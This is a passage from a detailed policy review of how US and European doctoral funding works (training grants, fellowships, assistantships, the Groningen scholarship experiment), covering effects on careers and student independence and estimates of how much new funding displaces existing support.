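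| Went on to a postdoc | 77.9% | 59.9% | 47.6% |
| Working in a research career in 1995 | 87.2% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| Tenured or tenure-track post | 39.3% | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Applied for an NIH or NSF grant | 46.3% | 35.0% | 26.3% |
| Won a grant, among those who applied | 66.8% | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| Articles after the doctorate (1981–82 graduates) | 12.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

Trainees did better on every measure. Multiplying the share who applied for a federal research grant by the share of applicants who succeeded suggests that about 31% of trainees eventually won one, compared with 19% of non-trainees from departments with training grants and 12% of those from departments without.

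Trainees and fellows already differed from other graduates before NIH funded them. In biomedicine, 26% of them had attended a selective undergraduate college, compared with 13% of other graduates of departments with training grants and 7% of graduates of other departments. NIH had no test scores or other direct measure of the students' ability. Some programme directors told Pion that they gave places to their best students, while others also considered who had alternative funding.

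Even the comparison with other students from departments with training grants doesn't fully account for differences between departments. Among trainees and fellows, 82% graduated from a university in the top quarter for biomedical research, compared with 63% of the other students from those departments. Pion pooled the departments rather than pairing each trainee with a student from the same department, which would have made the two shares equal. If a leading department has 20 trainees and 10 other students, and a weaker one has 5 trainees and 20 others, the leading department supplies 80% of the trainees but only a third of the other students. Trainees would then do better on average even if the grants had no effect.

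Pion used regressions to adjust for differences such as field, the university's reputation, postdoctoral training and later faculty jobs. After these adjustments, NIH support had a small association with finishing sooner. Trainees were also more likely to take a postdoc, and they won grants more often than other applicants from departments with training grants. NIH support had no further association with research employment, applying for grants or publications.

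These adjustments may remove part of the benefit along with the selection bias. If a traineeship leads someone to take a postdoc, and the postdoc leads to more papers, comparing only people with similar postdoctoral training hides that benefit, as Pion recognises. The regressions also can't account for talent or commitment that the data don't record. The raw gaps therefore probably overstate the grant's effect, while the adjusted results could be too small or too large. NIH's *Executive Summary* of the report calls the evidence of a direct effect "less strong" than the evidence that trainees did well.

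In the behavioural sciences, trainees were no more likely than other students from departments with training grants to have attended a top-ranked university (69% and 72%). The gap in research employment was also much smaller than in the biomedical sciences, at 56.6% against 53.6%, and could easily be due to chance. This would be expected if university ranking explained much of the biomedical gap. But behavioural trainees typically had two years of support instead of three, and their smaller numbers made real differences harder to detect. They finished almost a year sooner than the other students (7.3 years against 8.2), though only a very small part of that advantage remained after adjustment.

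In both fields, trainees who received their places in the first three years of the doctorate finished sooner than those who received them later. Early support may let students concentrate on courses before they have to work on a research grant. Alternatively, programmes may have used later places to help students who were already behind because their projects had gone wrong.

The study provides little evidence on whether training grants help students finish, because it compared only people who had earned doctorates. An estimated 76% of NRSA recipients completed their doctorates, but Pion gives no comparable figure for other students in the same departments.

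Comparing trainees with other students in the department also does not measure what a grant does for the department as a whole. Students without a traineeship may benefit from the courses and seminars that the grant pays for, and if they do, the gap between them and the trainees understates the programme's value. This matters more for a training grant than for a fellowship, because a training grant is partly meant to improve the department.

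### Postdoctoral trainees

Training grants also support postdocs, whose next step is often a permanent job. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* (Mueller, Schnirel and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 former T32 postdocs at Stanford with 2,021 others in health-related fields. It excluded foreign postdocs, who can't hold a T32 place.

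About 40% of these postdocs obtained faculty jobs, with no significant difference between the two groups. T32 postdocs were more likely to get faculty jobs that were mainly research, and this difference was statistically significant. Among postdocs from underrepresented minorities, 31.3% of those on a T32 got such a job, compared with 16.9% of the rest, but the T32 group had only 32 people and the difference was not statistically significant.

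The researchers conclude that structured programmes strengthen the supply of academic scientists, but their evidence better supports their title, which refers only to a correlation. They compared proportions without adjusting for earlier publications, type of degree or field. Programmes choose their postdocs, and probably favour people who already want research careers. The comparison group may also include 54 to 108 T32 postdocs whom the researchers could not identify, which would make the two groups look slightly more alike.

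Stanford had records of its other postdocs, but comparison groups used to be harder to find because universities did not track postdocs working on research grants, as the National Research Council's *Advancing the Nation's Health Needs* (2005) points out. Like the results of the F32 studies, the Stanford results may not apply to doctoral students.

### Programmes for new fields

A training grant can bring together students and professors from separate departments. NSF's Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) funded groups of students from several disciplines around a common theme, and the NSF Research Traineeship (NRT) replaced it in 2014. Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training usually recruit a cohort each year for a four-year doctorate in one area, with shared courses. A few of them focus on safe AI. The new NIGMS area for quantitative and computational work similarly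 takes students from either a biological or a quantitative background, and it covers machine learning.

NIH's records show that training grants can shift towards growing fields. Between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, neuroscience rose from 5% to 9% of the biomedical doctorates that NRSA awards supported. Nursing, where the doctorate was still fairly new, rose from 1% to 4% of all NRSA recipients. These shares don't show whether the fields would have grown as quickly without NRSA support.

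The T32 rules favour fields that already have some depth. A programme needs enough professors with current research grants, enough potential trainees and a record of successful graduates. A university with two specialists in a subject and no graduates yet would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions. It could instead build on a neighbouring discipline, but the new subject might then become a minor part of an existing doctorate. A funder that wants to start a field would have to relax the conditions, which would leave it with less evidence for choosing between applicants.

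Judging such a programme by its graduates' careers can also mislead. Students who apply to a doctorate that combines computer science and law probably already want to work across the two, so many might later do so even if the programme had no effect. An evaluator would do better to compare universities that won the grant with those that applied and lost. The evaluator would look at new courses, joint supervision and the number of people working in the field, and would follow these after the grant ended to see whether they lasted.

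### The case for replacing assistantships

In 2012 an NIH taskforce recommended moving students from assistantships to traineeships and fellowships. The National Research Council had made a similar recommendation in 1998. The main argument for the move is accountability because, as ASPET points out, NIH reviewers judge programmes on how well they train students but rarely judge individual professors on this.

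*Improving Graduate-Student Mentorship by Investing in Traineeship Grants* (Institute for Progress, 2022) proposes extending the T32 model to every federal agency that awards at least $100 million a year in research grants. It argues that assistantships lead to unreasonable workloads and poor relationships with advisers because they tie a student's training to the adviser's money. It describes training grants as a proven way to strengthen mentoring.

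The proposal's evidence doesn't support that claim. The proposal reports that 37% of NRSA recipients held faculty posts seven to eight years after the doctorate, compared with 16% of graduates from universities without these grants, but in Pion's report those figures are for posts at top-ranked institutions. For all tenured and tenure-track posts, the figures are 39% and 32%. The proposal also relies mainly on the comparison with departments that had no training grants, where the students and universities differed most.

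Pion did not measure the quality of mentoring, so her results can't show whether it improved. A traineeship also doesn't remove a student's dependence on an adviser for long. The median biomedical recipient had 36 months of support in a doctorate that took 6.5 years on average. Only about 10% said a traineeship or fellowship had been their sole source of funding.

Some proposed reforms don't require moving students to another type of funding. The Institute for Progress also wants every student paid from a federal research grant to have a written development plan, and wants universities to consider mentoring when they promote professors. If better oversight is what helps students, an agency could require it as a condition of research grants. If students mainly need time free from assigned work, a fellowship would provide that too. The case for training grants is strongest where a department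 lacks good courses or a group of students working on related problems, since neither a fellowship nor an assistantship pays for those.

A wholesale shift to training grants would also have drawbacks. Under current rules it would exclude foreign students from the converted places, and Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's estimates suggest that fewer graduates might go into research.

Neither Pion's study nor the Stanford one isolates the causal effect of a training grant, and Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's estimates combine traineeships with fellowships. For a stronger study, researchers could use the review scores NIH holds in a regression discontinuity study of departments, and follow every student who entered, including those who never held a traineeship. They would have to account for departments that won on a second attempt and universities that paid for the proposed programme themselves.

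## Independence and skills under each arrangement

People who favour fellowships often say that this funding makes students more independent. Independence can mean choosing one's own thesis topic, being able to leave an adviser, or being able to lead research later on. These don't always go together. A student who designs her own thesis can still be unable to leave an adviser she has a bad relationship with. Spending five years on an assigned problem can teach a student how to run a laboratory.

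### Choosing a thesis topic

A fellowship doesn't provide a laboratory. A fellow who wants to study memory in mice needs animals, microscopes and people who know how to use them, and advisers mostly pay for these from grants for specific projects. The adviser also has to care enough about the topic to read drafts and argue about results. Fellows in laboratory sciences can therefore choose only among topics fairly close to the adviser's own work. A fellow in mathematics, or in a subject that relies on public data, has more choice.

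A research assistant can choose only among topics that the adviser's grants cover, though an adviser with several grants may offer several projects. A student on a training grant has more choice at first, but often faces the same limit after moving onto the adviser's grant.

Dutch universities usually employ their doctoral students, but an experiment that began in 2016 let them pay some as scholarship holders instead, which came close to testing how much the form of payment matters. The government wanted more people to earn doctorates, better preparation for the job market and more room for students to propose their own research. The University of Groningen signed up for 850 places in the first round and 650 in the second, and Erasmus University Rotterdam for 15. According to Erasmus Magazine's *PhD network calls evaluation of Groningen’s PhD student experiment ‘slanted’*, scholarship holders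 cost a university less than employees, so universities may also have had financial reasons to take part.

The scheme was controversial from early on. The University of Groningen (2019) welcomed an interim evaluation that judged its approach successful. PNN, the Dutch network for doctoral candidates, replied that the evaluation had clear shortcomings. It said scholarship students felt like second-class candidates and did not believe they had gained the extra freedom the scheme promised.

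In their final evaluation, *Eindevaluatie experiment promotieonderwijs*, Lommertzen, de Visser and colleagues (2022) compared 153 scholarship students and 445 employed doctoral students at Groningen.

| | Scholarship students | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Designed all or most of the project themselves | 40% | 16% |
| Designed it jointly with supervisors | 35% | 24% |
| Supervisors designed all or most of it | 23% | 50% |
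| Nobody else worked on the same topic | 53% | 30% |
| Project related to other doctoral students' projects | 20% | 37% |
| Project belonged to a national or international consortium | 6% | 23% |

Scholarship students had much more say than employed students in designing their projects, but they didn't feel much freer once the work began. In both groups, nearly four in five said they could make their own choices about direction and methods, and more than four in five said the project had room for their own ideas. Employed students may have applied for projects they already liked, and may also have gained more control as they learned the subject.

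The gap in project design may overstate the scholarship's effect. Lommertzen and colleagues note that people who already had their own proposal may have been more likely to get a scholarship place. The gap is also smaller in practice than it looks. One interviewee described advertisements with a page and a half on the research a department wanted, and said that the proposal belonged to the student only in name.

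More than a third of the scholarship students misread the survey's questions about their status, so the questionnaire classified them as employees and skipped the questions for scholarship students. The evaluators left these students out of the comparison and found that their satisfaction differed on a few points from that of the remaining students.

### Leaving an adviser

Supporters of the Dutch scheme expected scholarship students to find it easier to change supervisor, since the supervisor was not their boss and the scholarship was personal. The survey found only a small difference. Among scholarship students, 19% thought a change was impossible, compared with 26% of employees, and only 7% of each group were sure they could do it. About as many scholarship students (14%) as employees (12%) had considered changing. As with the NSF fellowship, a student who wants to change must still find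 another professor willing to take them.

The Groningen scholarships came from the student's own university, which makes them more like an American university fellowship than an NSF award. Interviews with 23 engineering doctoral students at a selective public university in the United States suggest that this difference matters. The interviews took place in autumn 2019 and lasted about an hour each. All the students had been funded mainly by a fellowship for at least a semester. Eighteen had held awards from outside the university and eight had held internal ones, with three students counted in both groups. The researchers coded the transcripts for signs of agency, which included students' sense that they could pursue their own goals and the steps they took to do so.

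Two students had used multi-year external awards to leave their advisers. One had been working 60 hours a week for an adviser who told her it wasn't enough. When she left, he told her to give up the fellowship because he thought he was responsible for it, and she refused. Others stayed but felt that the option of leaving gave them a stronger position. One took a summer internship that her adviser disliked, reasoning that he couldn't forbid it because he didn't pay her.

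Students with internal awards described this kind of freedom less often, partly because their awards typically lasted one or two years instead of three or four, and a new adviser would soon have had to fund them. Professors may also nominate students for internal awards, and these students were less sure whether the money would follow them to another adviser, but asking could offend the person who controlled their future.

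Students who started graduate school with an external award felt they could approach more professors, while those who won one in their second year or later mostly carried on with the same project.

These interviews are good evidence of how a portable award can help, but not of how often it does. The researchers did not interview a comparison group of research assistants and could not speak to students who had already dropped out. Nineteen of the 23 interviewees were women, in a field where most students are men. The researchers also acknowledge that people who like to act independently may be more likely to apply for fellowships.

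A trainee's place doesn't depend on one professor the way a research assistant's job does, and the trainee can take a problem to the programme director. A student who finds it hard to confront an adviser may benefit more from an outsider with some authority than from a portable stipend.

### What students say they learned

Students who aren't tied to a grant could also miss the training that comes with working on one. Grote, Patrick and colleagues (2021) looked for this disadvantage in *STEM doctoral students’ skill development*, a survey of 719 doctoral students in science and engineering. They selected 35 universities with large or highly ranked programmes, and administrators at 25 of them sent out the survey in autumn 2019.

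Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much their main source of funding had helped them learn how to do various things. Grote and colleagues grouped the answers into four skills and counted an average of 4 or more as a high score. The table compares each group's odds of a high score with those of research assistants, controlling for field, year of study, gender, race, citizenship and membership of a research group. A figure below 1 means lower odds, and an asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant. The last column shows what percentage of each group would have a high score if half of research assistants did.

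| Skill | External fellows | University fellows | Teaching assistants | External fellows with a high score, if 50% of research assistants have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Teamwork and project management | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 27% |
| Training and mentoring peers | 0.31 | 0.73* | 1.88 | 24% |
| Communication | 0.42 | 0.68* | 0.95* | 30% |

External fellows reported much less development than research assistants in all four skills. The gaps are even larger in the researchers' full models, with odds ratios from 0.26 to 0.41. Those models also control for how well students thought their funding matched their career goals, a measure based partly on ratings of whether the funding "offers skill development opportunities". That rating is very close to the outcome itself, so the simpler models in the table are easier to interpret.

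The wording of the survey probably accounts for part of the gap. An assistantship is a job, so students naturally credit it with what they learned at work. A fellowship is a payment, so a fellow who learned the same technique in the same lab might credit the adviser or the research group and give the fellowship a low score. Nearly all external fellows (97%) belonged to a research group, compared with 93% of research assistants. Grote and colleagues suggest that fellows may do a narrower range of tasks within the group, but the survey results could reflect either this or a difference in how students gave credit.

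Selection could also make fellowships look worse than they are. People who win national awards may arrive with more research experience and so have less to learn, or they may judge themselves by a higher standard. The survey did not measure students' skills before they started. It also has no reliable response rate, and only 116 of the students were external fellows.

Students' own reports of what they learned sometimes differ from tests of their skills. Teaching assistants were by far the least likely to say that their funding had taught them research skills. Yet Grote and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Feldon and colleagues scored research proposals written by graduate students. Students who both taught and did research improved more at forming testable hypotheses and designing experiments than students who only did research. Teaching assistants may learn more about research from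 explaining methods to undergraduates than they realize.

The survey's most believable results are those for teamwork and mentoring, because a student with a separate project has fewer chances to practise either. The Dutch figures fit this explanation, since scholarship students were much more likely to be the only person working on their topic. The results for research skills are less convincing because they conflict with a 2018 study by Horta and colleagues, which Grote and colleagues also cite. In that study, students in Portugal with personal grants, which resemble fellowships, had higher research productivity than students paid from project grants.

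An assistantship doesn't guarantee good training either. Some assistants work on a small part of a project and never take part in designing it. In interviews with 13 doctoral students outside science and engineering, Niemczyk found in 2015 that many thought their supervisors were too busy to train them and would rather hire people who already had the skills.

### Leading research later

Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, compared autonomy with performance among 791 doctoral students of 162 professors in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy did worse in the short term but better in the long term. Surveys of current students can't measure long-term outcomes such as who goes on to lead research.

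Professors lose the most in the short term when students work independently. A student who tries her own approach makes mistakes that an experienced supervisor would have avoided, so the laboratory gets its results later. If she becomes an excellent scientist ten years later, the supervisor generally gains little. Shibayama concludes that this conflict of interest leads supervisors to give students too little autonomy.

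Supervisors can sometimes recover the cost through students' labour or the reputation of former students. According to Shibayama, this typically happens when students explore a narrow range of topics, which makes their work less original. A student may therefore have plenty of freedom in how to tackle a problem but very little to choose an unusual one.

Shibayama did not assign autonomy at random, so supervisors may have given more of it to their best students. But the best students would normally do better in the short term too, so ability alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. Ambition might explain it, because a student who insists on a difficult project of her own could publish slowly at first and do well later, however much freedom her supervisor allows.

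*Early career training and development of academic independence*, also about life scientists in Japan, found that scientists whose supervisors had given them more control over the early stages of research, such as deciding what to study, later tended to reach higher ranks and have more independence within their organisations. These outcomes are closer to what funders usually mean when they say they want independent researchers. The link could partly reflect the confidence or talent that led supervisors to trust these scientists.

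Neither study compares fellows with research assistants. An assistant with a generous professor can have much more freedom than a fellow with a controlling one. A fellowship should reduce the adviser's financial risk in giving a student freedom, because a fellow's slow year doesn't use up salary from a grant. But that year still takes up the adviser's time, laboratory space and materials, so a funder who relies on the stipend alone removes only part of the adviser's reason to withhold freedom.

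### Which advisers students choose

A portable award lets a student approach more professors, but she still has to choose one who suits her. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026) give some idea of how much this choice can matter in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, a study of 250,838 people who earned doctorates at 312 US universities between 2006 and 2019. They classed advisers by how long they had held their own doctorates during most of the student's training, with less than ten years counting as early-career and more than twenty as late-career.

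Students of early-career advisers published slightly more during the doctorate. Students of late-career advisers published less than they did, by about 6% of the average output for their field and year, and had lower citation rates. Within five years of graduating, students of early-career advisers had 27.5% higher odds of a US faculty post than students of late-career advisers, and 16.2% higher odds than students of mid-career advisers. In mathematics and computing, the gap between students of early- and late-career advisers was 15.9%, and it was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for students' publications.

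Former students of older advisers were more likely to continue working with the adviser's collaborators without the adviser, with odds 24% higher in mathematics and computing. In some fields, graduates who got faculty posts were also more likely to get one at a highly ranked university if their adviser was mid- or late-career, though this did not hold at every level of the rankings.

Hong and colleagues matched students on characteristics such as publications before the doctorate and university rank. They could not observe why students chose their advisers, and they say unrecorded differences between advisers may still bias the results. For example, a new professor may attract students who are especially keen on academic jobs. The differences in output are also small, so the adviser's character and interests probably matter more to any one student than the adviser's age.

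The study has no data on how the students were paid, but it suggests that a fellowship could help a student join a professor who has just started a laboratory. New professors often have less grant money than established ones and may not be able to promise an assistant several years of pay, but a fellow can join them anyway. Being able to move the fellowship is also more useful in that case, because a new professor who doesn't get tenure may have to leave before the student finishes.

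### Combining freedom with supervision

Control and supervision are easy to confuse because a research assistant often gets both from the same person. An adviser can use a weekly meeting to assign tasks or to criticise the student's own plan. The engineering students had both good and bad experiences of freedom. One designed his own thesis project and discussed it with his adviser every week. Another said her adviser thought he didn't need to tell her what to do because he wasn't paying her. She abandoned several projects, and a second adviser had to step in during her fourth year.

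Other evidence suggests that students can have both independence and close supervision. NSF fellows published with their advisers at least as often as comparable students. Shibayama's *Impact of Ph.D. training* linked the careers, performance and satisfaction of 5,000 Japanese doctoral graduates in a national survey to how often they received supervision and how their supervising team worked. A funder can ask for frequent meetings or a second supervisor without giving either supervisor control over the student's topic.

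Independence can still conflict with good supervision. Advisers give the best advice on problems close to their own research, so a student who picks a distant topic will often get weaker supervision, however many meetings the funder requires. Shibayama's results also suggest that greater autonomy slows students down at first, so a funder that judged fellows by their papers after two years would push them back towards safe projects.

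A fellowship could nevertheless require much of the structure that an assistantship provides by default. Groningen expects all its doctoral students, whether scholarship holders or employees, to agree a training and supervision plan within three months of starting. Some European funders require fellows to keep a career development plan up to date. A funder could also require regular meetings, membership of a research group and a second adviser from outside the group. It could pay the laboratory an allowance for materials, which would give the adviser a reason to take the fellow's project seriously.

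The details would determine whether such rules protected the student or the adviser. If a funder stopped paying whenever an adviser withdrew support, the adviser could threaten to end the student's funding. A safer rule would let the student report problems to the funder in confidence and would continue the stipend for a few months while she looked for a new adviser. That adviser would have to agree to a new plan, but the old one would have no veto.

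## Does a new award add a researcher?

A funder who pays for 20 fellowships may add far fewer than 20 researchers, because some of the fellows might have done a doctorate without the award. Economists use the term displacement for the share of new support that replaces money the student would have received anyway. They studied it in American job-creation programmes of the 1970s, where some of the federal money paid for workers whom local governments would have hired without it.

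### Where the released money goes

When a second-year student who is paid from her adviser's grant wins a fellowship, the adviser no longer has to pay her and can use the money for something else. He might hire another student, but he could also hire a technician or buy a microscope. If he can't find anyone suitable before the grant ends, some of the money may go unspent. The number of doctoral students rises only if the money pays for a student who would otherwise have had no place.

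Whether a new award adds a researcher also depends on when the student wins it. If she wins a fellowship before starting graduate school, the department can offer the funding it had set aside for her to the next applicant on its list. If she wins it in her second year, that applicant has already gone elsewhere.

A new assistantship can also replace existing money. The professor might recruit a new student or move a current one out of a teaching post. If a current student moves, the department needs another teacher and could admit an extra student or hire a part-time lecturer. The funder usually has little say in these decisions.

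Programmes often give training-grant places to students they have already admitted, which frees university fellowships or money on professors' grants. If the programme uses these savings to admit more students, the grant still adds students. This could explain why enrolment rose at biomedical programmes that gained NIH traineeships and fellowships. A training grant can also attract other funding. According to *Graduate Training in Quantum Information Science and Engineering* (2026), one NSF-funded programme secured matching funds for about two extra fellowships a year for international students, whom the federal grant could not support.

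### Counting the students added

Let B be the funder's budget, c the full cost of one student's doctorate and d the displaced share. The number of students the funder adds directly is:

B × (1 − d) / c

The displaced money, B × d, is now available to advisers and universities. If they spend a share r of it on further students at the same cost, they add:

B × d × r / c

If r is 1, the two parts always sum to B/c, so displacement does not reduce the total. If r is 0, doctoral training loses all the displaced money. A funder therefore needs to know both how much money is released and what happens to it.

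In this example with invented figures, a student costs $40,000 a year in stipend, $20,000 in tuition and $10,000 in university overhead (25% of the stipend). The total is $70,000 a year, or $350,000 for a five-year doctorate, so a funder with $7 million can make 20 full awards. If 40% of the money replaces funding that students would have had anyway, the funder adds 12 students directly and frees $2.8 million. If advisers spend half of that on more students, they add another four.

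With no overhead, a doctorate would cost $300,000 and the budget would cover 23 students, while a 50% overhead rate would raise the cost to $400,000 and cut the number to 17. *Strategies in Education, Outreach, and Inclusion to Enhance the US Workforce* (2022), which is about accelerator physics, gives a similar range for the real cost of producing a PhD, $300,000 to $400,000 or more.

Suppose the funder offers partial awards of $140,000 each and leaves universities or advisers to find the other $210,000. The same $7 million reaches 50 students, and the other payers contribute $10.5 million. Whether this is better than 20 full awards depends on what the $10.5 million would otherwise have bought.

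| What the $7 million pays for | What happens to the other money | Students added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full awards, none displaced | None is released | 20 |
| 20 full awards, 40% displaced | Advisers spend none of the released money on students | 12 |
| 20 full awards, 40% displaced | Advisers spend half of it on students | 16 |
| 20 full awards, 40% displaced | Advisers spend all of it on students | 20 |
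| 50 partial awards | The $10.5 million would have paid for 30 other students | 20 |
| 50 partial awards | The $10.5 million would not have gone to students | 50 |
| 50 top-ups for students who already have full funding | Universities keep paying the full cost | 0 |

Partial awards beat full ones only if they draw in money that would not otherwise have gone to students. The top-up in the last row displaces no money, because the student keeps all their existing funding, but it adds no students. The formula for students added directly therefore applies only to awards that pay for whole places. A top-up could still be worthwhile if it kept students from dropping out or attracted better ones.

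In each of the table's last three rows, the funder could truthfully report that it had supported 50 students. The US Department of Energy's traineeships in accelerator science pose the same problem. They cap support at $110,000 per student, which is between a quarter and just over a third of the estimated cost of a doctorate, and research groups are expected to supply much of the rest.

The example also assumes that everyone hired with released money would otherwise have had no place. If 40% of them would have been funded anyway, and advisers again spent half of the money this released, the total would be 15 students instead of 16.

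### How universities respond

Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, tried to measure displacement directly. They counted full-time science and engineering graduate students, including master's students, at 200 universities in the autumns of 1983 and 1984. They then estimated:

university-funded students = a × externally funded students + effects of undergraduate numbers and staff size + a constant for each university

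If a is 0, outside money displaces no university-funded places, and if a is −1, each externally funded student replaces one the university would have paid for. The constant is there because rich and ambitious universities tend to have many students of both kinds, which could hide any displacement. With the constant included, the estimate depends on how each university changed over the year.

For every 100 additional students with outside funding, universities supported 22 to 23 fewer with their own money (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 36). The reduction for company and charity money was 20 to 21, statistically indistinguishable from that for federal money.

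The effect varies widely between universities. In smaller doctoral programmes, outside money had no clear effect on the university's own support. At the largest research universities, the coefficients imply a loss of roughly 25 to 43 university-funded places for every 100 new externally funded ones. A funder whose awards go mostly to these universities should therefore expect more displacement than the average suggests.

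| Field | Change in university-funded students per 100 more with outside funding |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | −48 |
| Psychology | −41 |
| Life sciences | −38 |
| Social sciences | −22 |
| Engineering | −20 |
| Mathematical sciences | −10 (not statistically significant) |
| Environmental sciences | +25 |

The mathematical sciences appear to include computer science, since the paper's enrolment figures combine the two. The low figure is encouraging for funders of computing doctorates, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 27 places to a gain of about 7, and the figure describes computer science departments of more than 40 years ago. An extra 100 externally funded students elsewhere in science and engineering were associated with about four more university-funded places in the mathematical sciences, which suggests that some universities moved savings between subjects.

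Ehrenberg and his co-authors also analyzed each type of support separately. Their coefficients add up to about 7 fewer university-funded students for every 100 additional outside fellowships and traineeships, and about 9 fewer for every 100 additional outside research assistantships. These totals are too close and too uncertain to show that one type of support displaces more university-funded students than the other. The breakdown is also unreliable, because it implies that 100 outside teaching assistantships eliminated 184 university-funded places, which is hard to believe.

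For every 100 additional research assistantships funded from outside, universities cut about 20 of their own but added about 11 teaching assistantships and 9 fellowships. A funder that meant to buy research time may therefore have paid indirectly for some teaching.

The study measures only the displacement of university money. If a student moves from an NIH research grant to an NSF fellowship and her adviser buys equipment with the freed grant money, the study would miss the displacement because she counts as externally funded before and after. This is a serious gap for judging fellowships, because many fellows would otherwise have worked on a professor's outside grant.

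The data also record only each student's largest source of support, which can exaggerate displacement. Ehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a student with a $15,000 tuition waiver who wins a $16,000 federal stipend. The survey would move her from the university's count to the federal one even if the university still paid for the waiver.

Counting students instead of dollars can hide displacement too. The economist Michael McPherson, in a comment published with the paper, imagines a student who wins a federal fellowship in place of a $15,000 university one. The university spends $5,000 of the savings on a student who would have had nothing and $10,000 on something unrelated. It still supports the same number of students, so the count shows no displacement, even though two-thirds of the money no longer goes to student aid.

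Ehrenberg's team and McPherson expected universities to treat lasting funding differently from one-off funding. McPherson suggests that a dean would first move existing students onto the new funding, then admit more students if the money kept coming. If that is right, a one-year comparison overstates the displacement a permanent programme would cause, and a funder that commits to awards for ten years should add more students per dollar than one that makes a single large round. The accelerator-physics paper similarly criticises five-year traineeship grants for being much shorter than the time it takes to establish a reputable PhD programme, which requires several cohorts.

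### The national estimate

Long-run evidence is more favourable. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on nearly everyone who has earned a STEM doctorate in the United States since 1950 to examine who paid for their training. Its evidence suggests that when the government funds more doctoral trainees, the number of doctorates rises roughly one for one. Taken at face value, this means little or no net displacement.

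Their estimate relies on differences in government support between agencies and over time. Agencies' budgets don't all move together, and each agency favours certain subjects. If the Department of Energy paid for many more students while NIH did not, for example, a researcher could check whether doctorates then rose faster in physics than in biology. Comparing agencies helps to separate the effect of funding from trends that affect every subject, such as population growth.

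This reasoning is weaker if Congress gives more money to a subject because employers want graduates and many students are already applying, since the number of doctorates would then have risen anyway. The working paper's cautious wording, "roughly one for one", also leaves room for some displacement.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the loss of 22 to 23 university places per 100 in the 1980s. Over several years, universities can spend freed-up money on larger classes, as McPherson expected. Government research grants also pay for equipment and professors' time, which lets a department train more students than the stipends alone would.

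A small private funder may add fewer researchers per award than this national average. Large federal programmes give universities a reason to plan for bigger classes, but 20 fellowships spread across 15 universities probably won't change any department's admissions target. A selective funder also tends to choose people who already have good offers. Even the unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's F32 study may often have found other funds. If nearly all of a funder's winners would have entered a doctorate anyway, most of the direct effect disappears, whatever the national figure.

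A small funder can also do better by choosing people whom other funders exclude or departments with more good applicants than places. Undark (2025), a science magazine, reported that federal cuts have led some universities to reduce or pause PhD admissions, so such departments may now be easier to find.

A funder interested in one subject may also count success differently. If a physicist works on climate models instead of lasers because of a fellowship, climate science gains a researcher and physics loses one, but the number of doctorates stays the same. The national estimate can't measure climate science's gain.

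An extra doctorate doesn't guarantee an extra researcher either, because the graduate still needs a research job. One researcher interviewed by Undark thought smaller PhD classes might not be bad, because there are so few faculty posts. The economist Donna Ginther, however, warned of a devastating blow to science, since discoveries can take a decade or two to reach the market.

### Students per dollar

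Funding research projects can be an expensive way to produce doctorates. *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007) compared US federal spending on astronomy research with the number of related doctorates four years later. An extra $100 million was associated with 40 to 50 more doctorates, or $2 million to $2.5 million each. This is only a correlation, and most of the money came from NASA. Research spending pays for far more than students, so the figure isn't evidence of waste, but it shows how little of a research budget may reach them.

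Agencies also differ in what their awards pay for. *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) linked payroll records at seven research universities to national survey data on the 8,931 people who earned doctorates there in 2011 and 2012. It found that NSF supported more graduate students per dollar than other federal agencies. In the last two years of their doctorates, 1,736 of these graduates received money from NSF and 1,604 from NIH, although NIH's budget is several times larger. In computer science, NSF supported 123 of the 156 graduates with federal funding.

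This comparison of average spending doesn't show that an extra dollar for NSF would add more students than an extra dollar for NIH. NIH grants also pay for many postdocs, laboratory staff and studies of patients. The researchers describe their analysis as purely descriptive, and it doesn't estimate how many students would have found other support.

Chang and colleagues also show that adding up funders' own totals counts some people more than once. The agencies' totals sum to 4,793 graduates, but only 4,116 people received federal money, because some had money from more than one agency. On average, those 4,116 drew federal pay for only 10 of the 24 months and from 1.7 grants. A new award often replaces parts of several grants, which makes it hard to trace where the released money goes.

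### Paying for students or for their labour

A funder can increase the supply of scientists by paying students directly, or increase the demand for scientists by paying employers to do research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues that American policy had relied too heavily on demand. His reasoning starts from an identity:

spending on research = number of scientists × average wage

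He assumes for simplicity that scientists are the only input to research. If a country has 1,000 scientists who earn $100,000 each, spending is $100 million. When the government adds $10 million and no more scientists are available, firms compete for the existing 1,000 and wages rise to $110,000. Spending has gone up by 10%, but the amount of research hasn't changed. Each firm that receives a subsidy may hire more people, but it hires them away from other firms.

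Romer cites estimates by Austan Goolsbee that fit this account. In the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%, so part of the money went to higher wages, at least in the short run.

Romer gives two reasons why the number of scientists might respond slowly. First, students often don't know what they would earn. His research assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments for information, and none provided salary figures for their graduates, while seven of ten business schools did so in their first reply. Second, universities may be reluctant to expand science teaching at the expense of other departments. Romer's proposals include a new type of fellowship for graduate students, backed by a substantial increase in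 funding.

Romer's argument doesn't fully apply to research assistantships. He is criticising tax credits and grants for research in private firms, which hire people who are already trained. An assistantship creates demand for a student's labour, but it also pays for her training as a scientist. Universities often set standard stipends, so extra grant money is more likely to fund more students than to raise their pay. Funding is more likely to raise wages without adding researchers when it pays for postdocs or experienced researchers in a subject where few exist.

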